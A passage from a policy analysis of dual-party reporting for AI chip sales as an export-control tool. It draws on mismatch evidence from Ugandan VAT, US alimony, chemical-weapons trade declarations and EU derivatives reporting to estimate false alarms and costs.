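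| Reseller hiding stock, honest buyer | No record | Nothing in particular |
| Smuggler, knowing buyer in China | No record | No record |

In the second deal, the parties' interests conflict much as they do under VAT, but with the roles reversed. The buyer would rather hide the purchase, while the seller wants to report it, provided that reporting ends the seller's responsibility for the chips, as a car seller's notice does in California. In the third deal, the honest buyer would probably file because the law requires it, but would lose nothing by forgetting. The fourth deal resembles a cash sale to a private customer, except that the parties may gain far more than the tax on one purchase.

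Taxes already give some chip buyers a reason to document purchases. Singapore's 9 percent goods and services tax works like a VAT, so a registered reseller that buys servers from a local distributor wants an invoice to reclaim the tax it paid. It wants one even if it plans to send the servers to China, because exporters can generally reclaim this tax although they charge none on their exports. A smuggler may therefore leave good evidence of its purchase with the Singaporean tax authority. But BIS would need Singapore's cooperation to see that evidence, and a tax invoice need not list serial numbers. Malaysia replaced its VAT with a single-stage sales tax in 2018, so it offers buyers no general credit for tax paid on purchases.

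A government could also make a tax deduction depend on the chip report. Companies normally deduct the cost of servers from their taxable profit over several years. If data centres could deduct only the servers they had registered, the honest buyer in the third deal would have a financial reason to report its purchase even if its supplier asked it not to. But the rule would work only in countries that adopted it, and it would give no incentive to a shell company that expects to close before its first tax return.

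The right to resell is another possible reward for reporting. If only a registered owner could lawfully sell an accelerator, a buyer that didn't report its purchase would have trouble reselling the chip to anyone who checked the register. This would matter to distributors and resellers, but much less to a company that intends to run its servers until they wear out. That company's purchase report is the one that the continuity check can't replace.

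A refundable deposit would work more like VAT. Suppose each owner had to leave $10,000 per accelerator with the authority and got it back only when the next buyer reported the purchase and paid its own deposit. B would then refuse to hand a server to C until C had filed. The last owner would get its deposit back once a recycler confirmed destroying the accelerator. Like wage withholding, a deposit would give the government the money before anyone could disappear.

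The deposit would have to be large to deter smugglers. The 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian shell-company case cost about $50,000 each, so at $10,000 per chip the company would have forfeited $24 million by sending them to China without a further report. If the Chinese buyer would pay more than $10,000 extra per chip, the smuggler could cover the lost deposit. At the same rate, an honest cloud company with 100,000 accelerators would have $1 billion tied up for as long as it kept them.

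## How often do two honest reports of one transaction disagree?

Before a chip authority accuses anyone of hiding a sale, it needs to know how often two honest reports of a sale disagree. Nobody has measured this for chips. Apart from EU derivatives reporting, the best-documented comparisons cover VAT in Uganda, alimony in the United States and international trade in chemicals. In each of these three, about half or more of the paired reports disagreed. None of the three involves only honest parties, so it is hard to separate mistakes from evasion.

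### Ugandan sellers and buyers

Since 2012, every VAT-registered firm in Uganda has had to file a monthly electronic return listing each sale to, and purchase from, another registered firm. The tax authority therefore gets two reports of the same sale, much as a chip authority would if both seller and buyer had to report.

Almunia, Hjort and colleagues, in *Strategic or Confused Firms?*, studied the returns of 22,388 firms for 2013 to 2016. They compared the total VAT a seller reported on a month's sales to a buyer with the total the buyer reported on the same purchases. The two figures differed in 79 percent of about 3.4 million comparisons. The seller reported less in 47 percent of all comparisons, and the buyer reported less in 32 percent.

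The researchers had already excluded gaps of up to 1,000 shillings (about 30 US cents) and cases where one firm reported the same amount a month or two after the other. Allowing gaps of up to 5 percent of the sale hardly changed the result. Comparing quarters instead of months raised the rate to 84 percent, although it should have removed most of the remaining timing problems. Presumably, a longer period gives firms more chances to leave something out.

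In most of these disagreements, one firm had reported nothing, rather than a different amount. This happened in about two-thirds of all the monthly comparisons. The same problem would appear to a chip authority as a missing report.

The direction of each gap gives some idea of the motive. A seller can save VAT by reporting too little and a buyer by reporting too much, so the 47 percent could be largely evasion. Evasion is a harder explanation to support for the 32 percent, because a buyer that leaves out a purchase loses the VAT credit for it. It might do this on purpose if it is also hiding sales and wants to look like a smaller business, but forgetting seems at least as likely.

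A single disagreement doesn't show which firm was wrong, so the researchers compared each firm's reports with those of all its partners. If a buyer's figures conflict with those of dozens of suppliers whose other customers agree with them, the buyer is probably at fault. The researchers' model treats each gap between two reports as the sum of an overall average, a buyer effect, a seller effect, a month effect and a remainder. A firm's two effects, weighted by how often it buys and sells, show whether its misreporting raised or lowered its own tax. Misreporting lowered the tax of 75 percent of firms and raised it for the other 25 percent. The second group's misreporting brought the government about $138 million that it would not otherwise have collected.

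The 25 percent figure is fairly robust. It falls to 23 percent if the sample includes only firms whose result is clearly different from zero, and to 17 percent on the extreme assumption that every firm also hid half its sales to consumers.

I am less sure about the 75 percent. The researchers counted any firm whose misreporting lowered its tax as strategic, and they accept that this may understate the number of mistakes. If confused firms were as likely to underpay as to overpay, the 25 percent that overpaid would be matched by about another 25 percent that underpaid by mistake. Roughly half of all firms would then be confused and half dishonest. Mistakes may not be that evenly divided, but the split depends heavily on what we assume about them.

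Imports provide better evidence of honest error, because the same firm makes both reports. An importer pays VAT at customs and later claims it back on its monthly return. In 34 percent of comparisons, firms claimed less than they had paid, and in 14 percent they claimed more. Some of the lower claims were probably correct, since goods for private use earn no credit, and some firms with no tax due that month may not have bothered to claim. Still, firms often claimed less than their own customs papers showed when claiming the full amount would have saved them money.

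Uganda did not systematically cross-check the returns in those years, so firms had little reason to be careful. In a later experiment, Almunia, Henning and colleagues (*Firm Networks and Tax Compliance*, 2025) randomly assigned enforcement letters to pairs of trading partners. The chosen pairs corrected 23.8 percent of their discrepancies, fourteen times the rate among the other pairs. Sellers made most of the corrections even when only the buyer had received a letter, so the firms had apparently talked to each other. Such contact is useful when both firms are honest, but if a chip buyer and seller are colluding, a letter to one will warn the other.

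### Former spouses

Under most US divorce agreements made before 2019, the person who pays alimony can deduct it from taxable income, and the former spouse must report it as income. The payer must give the recipient's taxpayer number, which lets the IRS find the recipient's return. Congress ended the deduction and the reporting requirement for later agreements.

TIGTA's *Significant Discrepancies Exist Between Alimony Deductions Claimed by Payers and Income Reported* (2014) compared payers' tax returns with recipients' for 2010. Of the 567,887 returns that claimed the deduction, an estimated 266,190, or 47 percent, did not agree with the recipient's return.

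| What the recipient had done | Returns | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Filed a return but reported no alimony | 122,870 | 46% |
| Reported less than the payer deducted | 75,383 | 28% |
| Filed no return, although the alimony alone required one | 36,795 | 14% |
| Reported more than the payer deducted | 24,642 | 9% |
| Unknown, because the payer gave no valid taxpayer number | 6,500 | 2% |

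As in Uganda, the most common problem was that one side reported nothing, which accounts for 60 percent of the disagreements. The 24,642 recipients who reported more than their former spouses deducted gained nothing from the difference, so it was probably a mistake. Some of the 75,383 who reported less may have been right, because a payer with two former spouses could deduct both payments together.

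Unlike the Ugandan researchers, the IRS could examine individual cases here. By the end of 2013 it had closed 8,837 examinations of payers and changed the deduction in 56 percent of them. When a deduction was valid, the IRS checked the recipient instead, and charged 1,372 recipients more tax. If no couple appears in both groups, the IRS found something to correct in about 72 percent of the cases. It had chosen these cases using filters meant to find the riskiest returns, so the rate for ordinary disagreements may be lower.

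TIGTA's *Additional Actions Are Needed to Reduce Alimony Reporting Discrepancies* (2019) still found disagreements between payers and recipients on 284,053 of 569,978 returns for 2016, or 50 percent. In fiscal 2016, 54 percent of examinations ended with no extra tax. The IRS changed its filters, and by fiscal 2018 that share had fallen to 48 percent. Not all of these examinations were false alarms, since the payer's deduction can be valid even when the recipient left out the income.

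When an examination leads to more tax, the cause may still be an honest mistake. The payer may have misread the rules on what counts as alimony or copied a number wrongly. In an IRS research project, 41 percent of sampled taxpayers who had given an invalid identification number for the recipient supplied the right one when the IRS wrote to them.

IRS managers had another difficulty. They told TIGTA that because they find these discrepancies by comparing two people's returns, the law does not let them tell a recipient exactly where the conflicting figure came from. A chip authority would have the same problem, so a chip rule should settle in advance how much of one company's report the authority may show to the other. If the authority cannot share the conflicting entry, two honest companies could each insist that their own records are correct and never find the typing error.

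### Chemicals that leave one country and arrive in another

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons and closely related chemicals, while the chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 have wider industrial uses. For Schedules 2 and 3, each member state adds up its companies' trade and declares a yearly total for each chemical and each partner country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compares what the exporting and importing states declared.

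In the declarations for 2023, OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 chemical transfers above the declaration threshold, or 70 percent. The rate was nearly the same for 2019, for which the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 out of 817, or 71 percent. These counts leave out small differences, because when both states declare a transfer, the OPCW counts a discrepancy only if their figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals.

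Schedule 1 chemicals are an exception. States declared 29 transfers for 2023. Both the sender and the receiver had notified the OPCW of 28 of them and declared them, while only the receiver had reported the other. The Stimson Center's *MATCH 2.0* attributes the easy matching to small quantities and advance notice. Both sides also report each transfer individually, so nobody has to reconstruct a yearly total.

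Chip reports would share that last advantage, since they would list individual items. But officials can sort out 29 transfers a year by telephone, while a chip authority would have to handle thousands of sales by companies of every size, some filing for the first time.

The OPCW has less evidence than the IRS on how many discrepancies are innocent, because it mostly relies on the states' own explanations. It asks them to choose a cause from a list, which includes an option for states that have checked their figures and found nothing wrong. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures Regarding the Collection and Declaration* (2017) lists differences in national rules and data collection as the most common causes for 2015. That is believable, but a state that had diverted chemicals would be unlikely to admit it. The Stimson Center's *Reconciling Discrepancies in the International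 Trade of Dual-use Chemicals* also attributes most discrepancies to differing national rules and clerical errors, but warns that any discrepancy could conceal chemicals diverted to weapons.

### Why honest chip reports would disagree

The OPCW's list of causes translates fairly well to chips. In these invented examples, both companies are telling the truth:

| Cause | Seller's report | Buyer's report |
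|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The number on the server | The number on the shipping box |
| Unit | 10 servers | 80 accelerators |
| Reporting period | A sale on 30 June | A delivery on 4 July |
| Partial delivery | 50 servers in May | 30 servers in May and 20 in July |
| Return | 50 servers sold | 48 servers kept |
| Threshold | 120 servers sold, 40 to each of three customers | Nothing |

**Identifiers.** According to OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), a state that mistakes one chemical for another can cause two discrepancies, because one total becomes too high and another too low. A wrong serial number likewise leaves two reports unmatched. Exporting states also sometimes declare a country that the chemical only passed through as the destination, and a chip seller could similarly name the freight forwarder as the buyer.

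Two honest reports can disagree because they use different units. States have reported litres instead of kilograms, and kilograms as tonnes. "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. Chip reports can also disagree because one product contains another. A designer may track the chip, a server maker the board it sits on, and a data centre the whole server. If the seller lists ten servers and the buyer lists the 80 accelerators inside them, the reports have no serial number in common and the authority has 90 unmatched entries.

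The manufacturer could prevent most of this by telling the authority which accelerators it put in which server. But the list would go out of date whenever a technician replaced a faulty board, so somebody would have to report repairs as well.

When a chemical shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporting state may declare it in one year and the importing state in the next. The OPCW then finds a discrepancy in both years. Matching chip reports by serial number rather than by reporting period would largely avoid this.

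**Partial deliveries and returns.** Suppose a seller reports 50 servers when it sends the invoice, and the buyer reports them as they arrive. If the last 20 arrive two months after the invoice, they may look missing until then. The rule could prevent this by making both parties report on delivery. Returns are harder to handle. A buyer may send back two faulty servers and the seller may cancel that part of the invoice, without either thinking of the return as a new transfer. If the buyer had already reported all 50, the register would still list the buyer as the owner of two servers that were back in the seller's warehouse. A rule that treats every return as a transfer would keep the register accurate, but each party would have to file another report, which it might forget to do.

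### A threshold that applies to only one side

Better forms and software would make most of these mistakes rarer, but they can't prevent the mismatches that a badly drafted threshold causes.

Suppose a dual-party rule applied the Grunewald and Fist limit of 100 items in three months to each company's own total. Suppose also that each of the 1,000 final customers in the earlier chain of 1,055 sales bought eight servers in those three months, and that each server counted as one item.

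| Sales | Number of sales | Seller's total | Buyer's total | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to distributors | 5 | 8,000 | 1,600 | Both |
| Distributors to resellers | 50 | 1,600 | 160 | Both |
| Resellers to customers | 1,000 | 160 | 8 | Seller only |

Nobody has broken the rule, but 1,000 of the 1,055 sales have only one report. Those 1,000 are also the final sales in the chain, so the threshold would remove the buyer's report where it is most useful.

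It can also happen that only the buyer has to report. A data centre that bought 60 servers from each of two small resellers would have to report all 120, but neither reseller would have to report anything if it had made no other sales.

Honest reports of the same trade already disagree in the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention's weight thresholds apply to a country's total trade, but some states apply them to each company. In an OPCW example with a one-tonne threshold, the importing state declares 2.6 tonnes, while the exporting state declares only 1.2 tonnes because it leaves out companies that each sold less than a tonne.

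An authority could prevent the unmatched reports that the threshold causes by attaching the duty to the sale, so that whenever the seller has to report, the buyer does too. The seller could print a notice on the invoice, since a customer buying eight servers can't be expected to know its supplier's quarterly total. This would be better than ignoring unmatched reports when a customer's purchases, as reported by all its sellers, total 100 or less, because a shell company could then avoid ever setting off an alarm by staying below that limit.

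### How many alarms would be real?

When real omissions are rare, even a low error rate can cause many more mismatches than the omissions do. Suppose there are 100,000 transfers, and only one party reports 100 of them. Both parties report the other 99,900, but each report has a 3 percent chance of containing a mistake that prevents a match.

If each report has a 97 percent chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that both reports of a transfer are correct is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94.1 percent. The other 5.9 percent of the 99,900 honestly reported transfers cause about 5,900 false alarms. Adding the 100 real omissions gives about 6,000 flagged transfers, of which fewer than 2 percent are real omissions.

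| Mistakes per report | False alarms | Real omissions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5,904 | 100 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1,988 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.05% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The measured disagreement rates are far above the 5.9 percent that a 3 percent error rate produces. They are a poor guide to the rate for chips, because they include evasion and most compare sums of money or weights, with no serial numbers to check. A large company that scans barcodes might get close to the bottom of the table, but a reseller who types 16-character serial numbers into a spreadsheet probably won't.

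Better matching can compensate for some typing errors. If Fellegi and Sunter's method for near-matches resolved 95 percent of the mistakes at the 3 percent error rate, about 295 false alarms would remain, and a quarter of all alarms would be real. This assumes that when one party fails to report, the method never matches the other party's report to an unrelated one.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many omissions there are. With 1,000 omissions instead of 100, about 15 percent of the alarms at the 3 percent rate would be real. A new rule might well start with many omissions, because many companies may not yet know they have to file.

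Even real omissions are usually not smuggling. If 10 of the 100 omissions concealed diverted chips, an official checking alarms at random would find one such case per 600 alarms at the 3 percent error rate, and one per 30 at 0.1 percent.

Whether 6,000 alarms are too many depends on what the authority does with them. Six export control officers could not visit 6,000 companies, but the authority could send each company an automated letter. TIGTA reported in 2014 that it cost the IRS 57 cents to print and mail a "soft notice", which suggests that the taxpayer check a return for a mistake. Dealing with a reply cost up to $33.21. At those rates, 6,000 letters would cost at most about $200,000, even if every company answered. The IRS still declined to send such letters about alimony, saying it didn't have the staff to process the corrections.

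The authority could also handle many of the 6,000 alarms together. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but one distributor whose software drops the last character of every serial number could cause 2,000 alarms, and one telephone call might resolve them all. In Uganda, 65 percent of the firms that overpaid through misreporting in one year did so again the next year, so carelessness seems fairly persistent. A chip authority could therefore use each company's record to rank its alarms. A missing report from a buyer whose last 5,000 all matched deserves a closer look than one from a buyer that is always late. A newly formed shell company has no record, so its first unmatched report should rank near the top.

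## What does the second report cost, and what did the EU learn by requiring it?

Since 2014, a European Union law, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), has required both parties to a derivatives contract to report it. Most of the matching steps described above for chips come from EMIR's procedure for comparing the two reports. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the repositories that collect these reports. According to its *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026), the system took in 13.8 billion events in the life of contracts in 2025.

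ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) ranks dual-sided reporting among the three biggest costs of the EU's transaction-reporting laws, and as the biggest for companies outside finance. The firms ESMA consulted said the main part of that cost was reconciliation after filing. They need staff and software to find out why the other party's report differs from theirs, agree on who is wrong, and send corrections.

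### From 40 percent matched to about 11 percent unpaired

Early on, only 40 percent of reported trades matched, though even that was better than some in the market had feared. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* gives this figure, which was probably the first official one. The trade publication Risk.net obtained it through a freedom of information request.

ESMA now publishes a set of monthly indicators. These figures come from ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026):

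| Problem | Share of records, mid-2024 | Share of records, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No report from the other party found | About 30% | 10–12% |
| The parties' numbers of open trades differ | About 30% | 10–12% |
| The parties' numbers of open positions differ | 55% | 10–12% |
| Valuation out of date | 25% | Below 5% |
| Maturity date blank or abnormal | About 11% | About 2% |

The old 40 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the new ones because it counts trades whose reports were paired and then agreed, while the top row of the table counts reports that were never paired.

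In April 2024, between the two sets of figures, the EU introduced new data standards known as EMIR Refit. Every repository now uses the same file format, and products without a securities number get a globally agreed code. ESMA credits these standards with much of the improvement since, but the change also caused errors. Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats* notes that repositories initially rejected 20 percent of records for errors, compared with 1.4 percent before the change. The rate later fell to between 1 and 2.5 percent. The mid-2024 column therefore reflects an unusually bad period, and some of the improvement since then is probably just recovery.

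The last two rows of the table cover blank maturity dates and old valuations, which a repository can spot without seeing the other party's report. Those errors fell at least as steeply as the pairing failures. This suggests that common formats and pressure from supervisors caused much of the improvement, and that firms would have cleaned up a good part of their data even if only one party had been required to report.

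The pressure came from a campaign in which 18 national authorities contacted 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, 149 of the problems had shrunk by at least half. ESMA attributes this largely to the campaign, but the share of unpaired reports in the whole market also fell by more than half over a similar period, so many of these firms might have improved anyway. Fines can't have contributed much, because in 2024 national authorities imposed two penalties or other measures for breaches of the EMIR reporting article, and the fines totalled €90,000.

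A chip authority could take some encouragement from this about honest companies, but dishonest ones are a harder problem. A company that wants to collect on a derivatives contract can't easily deny that the contract exists, so it has little to gain by not reporting it. A smuggler who already has the servers can use them without ever acknowledging the transfer.

Like the Ugandan researchers, ESMA can't tell in advance which party is wrong when two firms report different numbers of open trades, and the follow-up may involve authorities in two countries. BIS would have the same problem with a distributor in Singapore and a reseller in Malaysia, but it isn't the authority in either country. Even after a decade of practice, about one EMIR report in nine isn't paired with a report from the other party. DTCC's *ESMA Data Quality Report Raises the Bar* still lists pairing and matching among the critical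 weaknesses of EU reporting, though DTCC runs a trade repository and sells help with these problems.

### Who creates the shared code

Many pairing failures occur because the two parties enter different transaction identifiers, so the repository records two contracts with one report each. According to Finberg (2025), ESMA was already stressing before the 2024 change that both parties must use the same identifier.

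The EU rules set an order for who creates the shared identifier. If a clearing house or trading venue handled the contract, it does so. In a private deal, the parties can agree which of them creates it, and if they don't agree, a tie-break based on their company codes determines who does. Whoever creates the identifier must pass it on by 10 a.m. UTC on the next working day.

For chips, serial numbers would usually be enough to match the seller's report to the buyer's. A code for each sale would still help when the same server passes twice between the same two companies. The seller could create the code and print it on the invoice. Copying the code would not make the buyer's report less independent, because the buyer would still have to read the serial numbers off the machines that arrived.

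### When the bank writes both reports

The EU had begun to scale back the second report before its present review. A 2019 reform made financial firms "solely responsible, and legally liable" for reporting both sides of private derivatives contracts with small non-financial companies, such as a manufacturer that buys dollars in advance from its bank. The company only has to give the financial firm any details the firm could not reasonably be expected to have, and make sure they are correct.

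This saves the manufacturer a lot of trouble. It also means that the two reports match because the same bank wrote both, so if the bank gets the amount wrong, the error appears in both.

In the chip trade, the details most worth checking are who owns the buyer and where the servers are going, and the seller would have to get both from the buyer. The supplier that sold to the shell company in Malaysia would have copied the shell company's cover story onto both reports, so the reports would have matched.

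ESMA now wants to extend the arrangement to every derivatives contract between a financial firm and a non-financial company of any size. Non-financial companies make up about 55 percent of those required to report but account for less than 10 percent of reported trades. The EU can therefore free more than half of its filers from reporting and lose relatively few independent reports.

Chips have the opposite proportions. In the earlier chain, 1,000 of the 1,055 sales were to final customers. If suppliers reported for these customers, almost all independent buyer reports would disappear, including those the continuity check can't replace.

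### One report in the United States

The United States has never required a second report. Under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's rules, written after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, one party reports each swap, the kind of derivative the commission oversees. If only one party is a swap dealer, the dealer reports. If neither is, a financial firm generally reports rather than a non-financial one, and parties of equal rank choose which of them will report. When the parties agree a new swap on a regulated trading platform, the platform reports it.

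The other party must say so if it discovers an error. That may work well for honest mistakes, but a party that benefits from an error has no reason to look for it.

Europe's 40 percent match rate is an argument for dual-sided reporting as well as against it, though FX Markets thought it called the value of the practice into question. If 60 percent of trades did not match, at least one report of each was missing, wrong or in a different form, and a regulator with a single report per trade would have had no way to notice. The European system can look less accurate than the American one because only Europe has match rates, but American repositories can have the same errors.

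Britain copied EMIR into its own law when it left the EU, so it also began by requiring both parties to report. It adopted the new data standards in September 2024, five months after the EU. In a separate review of the rules on reporting securities trades, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has favoured asking firms for old records only when supervisors need them. ESMA plans a similar change to the EU's version of those rules, under which firms would normally have to correct reports going back three years instead of five. A chip register could not easily limit corrections to recent years, because a server sold four years ago may still be running.

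### For and against

In June 2025 ESMA asked for views on simplifying three overlapping laws: EMIR; MiFIR, which covers the reporting of trades in securities and derivatives; and SFTR, which covers securities lending and similar deals and, like EMIR, requires reports from both parties. A-Team Insight counted 108 responses. Most respondents named dual reporting among the main problems, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA publishes interim report on simplification of financial transaction reporting* (2026). The French financial-markets association AMAFI (2026) agrees, and favours an option that would take EU exchange-traded derivatives out of EMIR and have one party report for both more often. But the respondents mostly pay for the second report and supervisors mostly use it, so the responses are better evidence of its cost than of its value.

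ESMA writes that reconciling the two reports adds too little for supervisors where the reports largely repeat each other. But it also credits dual reporting with "important benefits": authorities can check one report against the other, notice gaps, and follow risk along a chain of intermediaries. It therefore rejected a full move to single-sided reporting, which would deprive authorities of their "independent data points".

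Yet ESMA's own plan gives up many of those independent data points. Once the bank fills in both sides of the report, ESMA would let repositories stop reconciling them, and the authorities would have two sets of fields from one source. ESMA accepts that the bank's internal controls would then matter more. It would also keep a separate EMIR duty for the parties to compare their portfolios directly, to manage risk. That duty is a safeguard because each party loses money if the other's books are wrong. A chip buyer and seller have a similar reason to compare the invoice with the delivery, but no such reason to compare records once the bill is paid.

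ESMA has not decided who should report contracts between two financial firms. The options include letting both continue to report some or all of the data. One obstacle to having only one firm report is that the other may have to give it clients' personal details, which the industry considers neither feasible nor desirable. Chip resellers who hide their customers from their suppliers would probably also object to sharing customer details.

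Some smaller complaints to ESMA would also apply to a chip rule:

- The name of the index behind a contract is free text, so two honest firms often write it differently. ESMA intends to go easier on mismatches in that field. A chip form should have as few such fields as possible.
- Firms must tell authorities about significant reporting errors. They say the expense lies in the permanent machinery for deciding whether an error is significant, even when they end up notifying nobody.
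- Companies in one group can get an exemption for contracts with each other, but they have to notify each national authority involved, wait up to three months, and notify again when the group changes.

The group exemption is worth considering for chips because the CNAS draft would count transfers between affiliated companies. A second report from a sister company is hardly independent, so a chip rule could drop it and lose little. The EU's experience suggests making the exemption automatic. ESMA now proposes a single notification at EU level, and the exemption would start once ESMA's system acknowledges a complete notification.

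### A price for everything except the second report

The slogan of ESMA's reform, "report once", means that a firm would send its data once for all three laws instead of separately for each. It doesn't mean that only one party to a trade would report, although ESMA wants more of that too.

To estimate the savings, the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 30 firms and other organisations, and ESMA scaled up their answers in three ways. By these estimates, reporting under the three laws now costs between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year, and the reform would save 22 to 24 percent of that. The headline figure in Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*, a saving of up to €1 billion, is the top of the range of estimated savings and comes from applying the raw survey answers to the whole market. ESMA warns that this method may be inaccurate if large firms dominate the sample.

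The saving comes from merging three systems, cutting duplicate channels and changing who reports, so it doesn't show how much the second report costs. Deloitte also looked at an option that would have changed little except dual-sided reporting, but the firms could not supply enough figures on its running costs for a full comparison. The EU has required two reports for over a decade, and many firms say the second is among their largest reporting costs, but nobody has published a good estimate of what it costs by itself.

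It is clearer that firms bear most of the cost. The 18 national authorities that answered ESMA's questions, together with the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, put their own spending on all three systems at about €19 million a year. Even on the lowest estimate, firms spend more than fifty times as much, partly because repositories send mismatches back to them to resolve. A chip authority with a small staff would have good reason to do the same, as long as it kept for itself the cases where one party denies the sale.

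The European duty still applies for now. ESMA published its recommendations on 2 July 2026, and the main ones need changes to EU law. If legislators finish by mid-2028, which ESMA calls the optimistic scenario, the new system could be running in the second half of 2031. A requirement that the bank report for every non-financial client could take effect sooner, but it also needs legislation.

### The purchase reports that Congress repealed

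The United States once tried to make almost every business report what it bought. Businesses already had to report payments of $600 or more a year to a freelancer or other unincorporated supplier of services. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended this rule to purchases of goods and to corporate suppliers, starting with payments in 2012. A café that spent $600 a year at an office-supply shop would have had to send a form to the shop and to the IRS.

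As with any duty on both parties to report, the purpose was to let the IRS compare the buyers' forms with the sales that sellers already declared on their tax returns. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected about $17 billion in extra revenue over ten years.

Small-business groups such as the National Federation of Independent Business objected strongly. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the IRS, also objected, warning that the duty would apply to about 40 million businesses and other organisations, including 26 million sole proprietors. Congress repealed the duty in April 2011, before anyone had filed a form.

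The $17 billion, spread over ten years and 40 million filers, comes to about $43 per filer per year. Collecting each supplier's taxpayer number, adding up the year's purchases and sending the forms could easily have cost a business more than that. The $600 threshold would not have helped much, because a business would still have had to track its spending with every supplier to find out which ones passed it.

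A duty to report chip transfers would be much narrower than the 2010 law, covering only a few expensive products that most businesses would never buy. Like that law, though, it would require reports from buyers, most of them small, who have no routine for reporting their purchases and nothing to gain from starting one.

### Pricing the buyer's report for chips

Suppose sellers already report 100,000 chip sales a year and a government requires buyers to report them too. The extra cost is the number of buyer filings times the cost of each, plus the number of mismatches between buyer and seller reports times the cost of resolving each. The estimate needs four assumptions.

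**Filings.** One report covers one sale, however many servers it includes, so there are 100,000 extra filings.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) allows five hours for 100 additional export filings, or three minutes each. A Federal Register notice (2025) about other export paperwork implies an average of 2.6 minutes, within a range from five seconds to two hours.

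**Cost of time.** $60 an hour including overheads, or $1 a minute. This is a round number, not a measured wage.

Resolving a mismatch would take the buyer, the seller and the authority an estimated 30 to 170 minutes in total. Nobody has timed this for chips, so both ends of the range come from other paperwork. The same April rule allows about 30 minutes for a request for an advisory opinion, in which a company asks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how a rule applies to it. BIS's *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* allows 170 minutes for reporting a breach.

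Filing then costs $300,000 a year. The cost of resolving mismatches depends on how common they are:

| Share of sales with a mismatch | Comparable case | Cost at 30 minutes each | Cost at 170 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Large companies with barcode scanners, perhaps | $30,000 | $170,000 |
| 6% | The earlier example with 3% mistakes per report | $180,000 | $1,020,000 |
| 11% | Unpaired EMIR reports at the end of 2025 | $330,000 | $1,870,000 |
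| 50% | Alimony | $1,500,000 | $8,500,000 |

Resolving mismatches takes more total time than filing when the share of sales with a mismatch passes a certain threshold, which is the time to file one report divided by the time to resolve one mismatch. If filing takes three minutes, the threshold is 10 percent for easy mismatches, which take 30 minutes each, and about 1.8 percent for hard ones, which take 170 minutes.

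The formula also helps explain the complaints in Europe. Software files most derivatives reports, so each filing takes very little time. At five seconds per report and half an hour per mismatch, resolving mismatches costs more than filing once 0.3 percent of reports disagree. Automating the form therefore makes the second report cheaper overall, but nearly all of the remaining cost is reconciliation. Better matching would reduce that cost. If software resolved 95 percent of the mistakes in the 6 percent row, people would have about 300 left to resolve, at a cost of at most about $51,000, much less than the cost of filing.

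Three minutes is too low an estimate for a company that has never filed before. Someone there has to learn that the rule exists, work out whether it applies, register with the authority and find the serial numbers. In the chain of 1,055 sales, a dual-party duty adds 1,055 reports and requires 1,000 companies to file that otherwise would not. The reports themselves cost about $3,200. If each new company spends two hours learning the rule, that costs $120,000 in the first year, almost forty times as much. These companies are also the most likely to make mistakes, so mismatches will probably be concentrated in their reports.

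These sums are small for this trade. Even with some 60 hard mismatches added, the first-year total for the chain is about $134,000, or $127 per sale, while the server in the earlier VAT example sold for $300,000. The second report looks more expensive when its cost is divided by the number of problems it helps uncover, but still defensible. In the 6 percent row with hard mismatches, filing and resolving together cost $1.32 million a year. If the 6,000 mismatches include 100 real omissions, each omission costs about $13,000 to find. If ten of those omissions conceal diverted chips, each diversion costs $132,000 to find, compared with the $120 million value of the Malaysian shell company's order alone.

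The authority's own time may be the tighter limit. If its officials spend 30 minutes on each mismatch, 6,000 mismatches take 3,000 hours, less than two people's work for a year. At the alimony rate, the work would need about fourteen people, more than twice the six export control officers BIS had for most of Asia.

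## Can one party file and the other only confirm?

When software does the filing, most of the work added by a second report is finding out why it differs from the first. A file-and-confirm duty avoids many of those differences because the buyer doesn't write a separate report. The seller files, and the authority shows the buyer a record filled in with the details the seller reported. The buyer accepts, corrects or rejects it by a deadline. A small data centre that has just bought eight servers could do this in a minute or two, without learning what an export classification is.

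But a buyer who accepts the record without looking at the servers adds nothing to what the seller reported. If the seller never files, the buyer has no record to respond to.

### When the buyer doesn't answer

Some buyers will ignore the notice, so the rule has to specify how the authority treats a missing response. The authority can treat it as consent and mark the record as confirmed when the deadline passes, or treat it as an alert and ask both parties what happened.

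In the earlier example of 10,000 transfers, sellers reported 9,000 and buyers reported 8,000. Suppose buyers answer 80 percent of notices, the same rate at which they filed reports of their own:

| Rule | Transfers on record | Sellers' omissions exposed, out of 1,000 | Silent buyers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent reports | 9,800 | 800 | 1,800 |
| File-and-confirm, silence is an alert | 9,000 | 0 | 1,800 |
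| File-and-confirm, silence is consent | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |

Under either version of file-and-confirm, the authority would miss the 800 sales that only the buyer would have reported. It could learn of some of them by requiring buyers to report any delivery for which they get no notice. But without the notice to remind them, many buyers would forget this duty. If buyers remembered for half of these sales, the authority would learn of 400 more.

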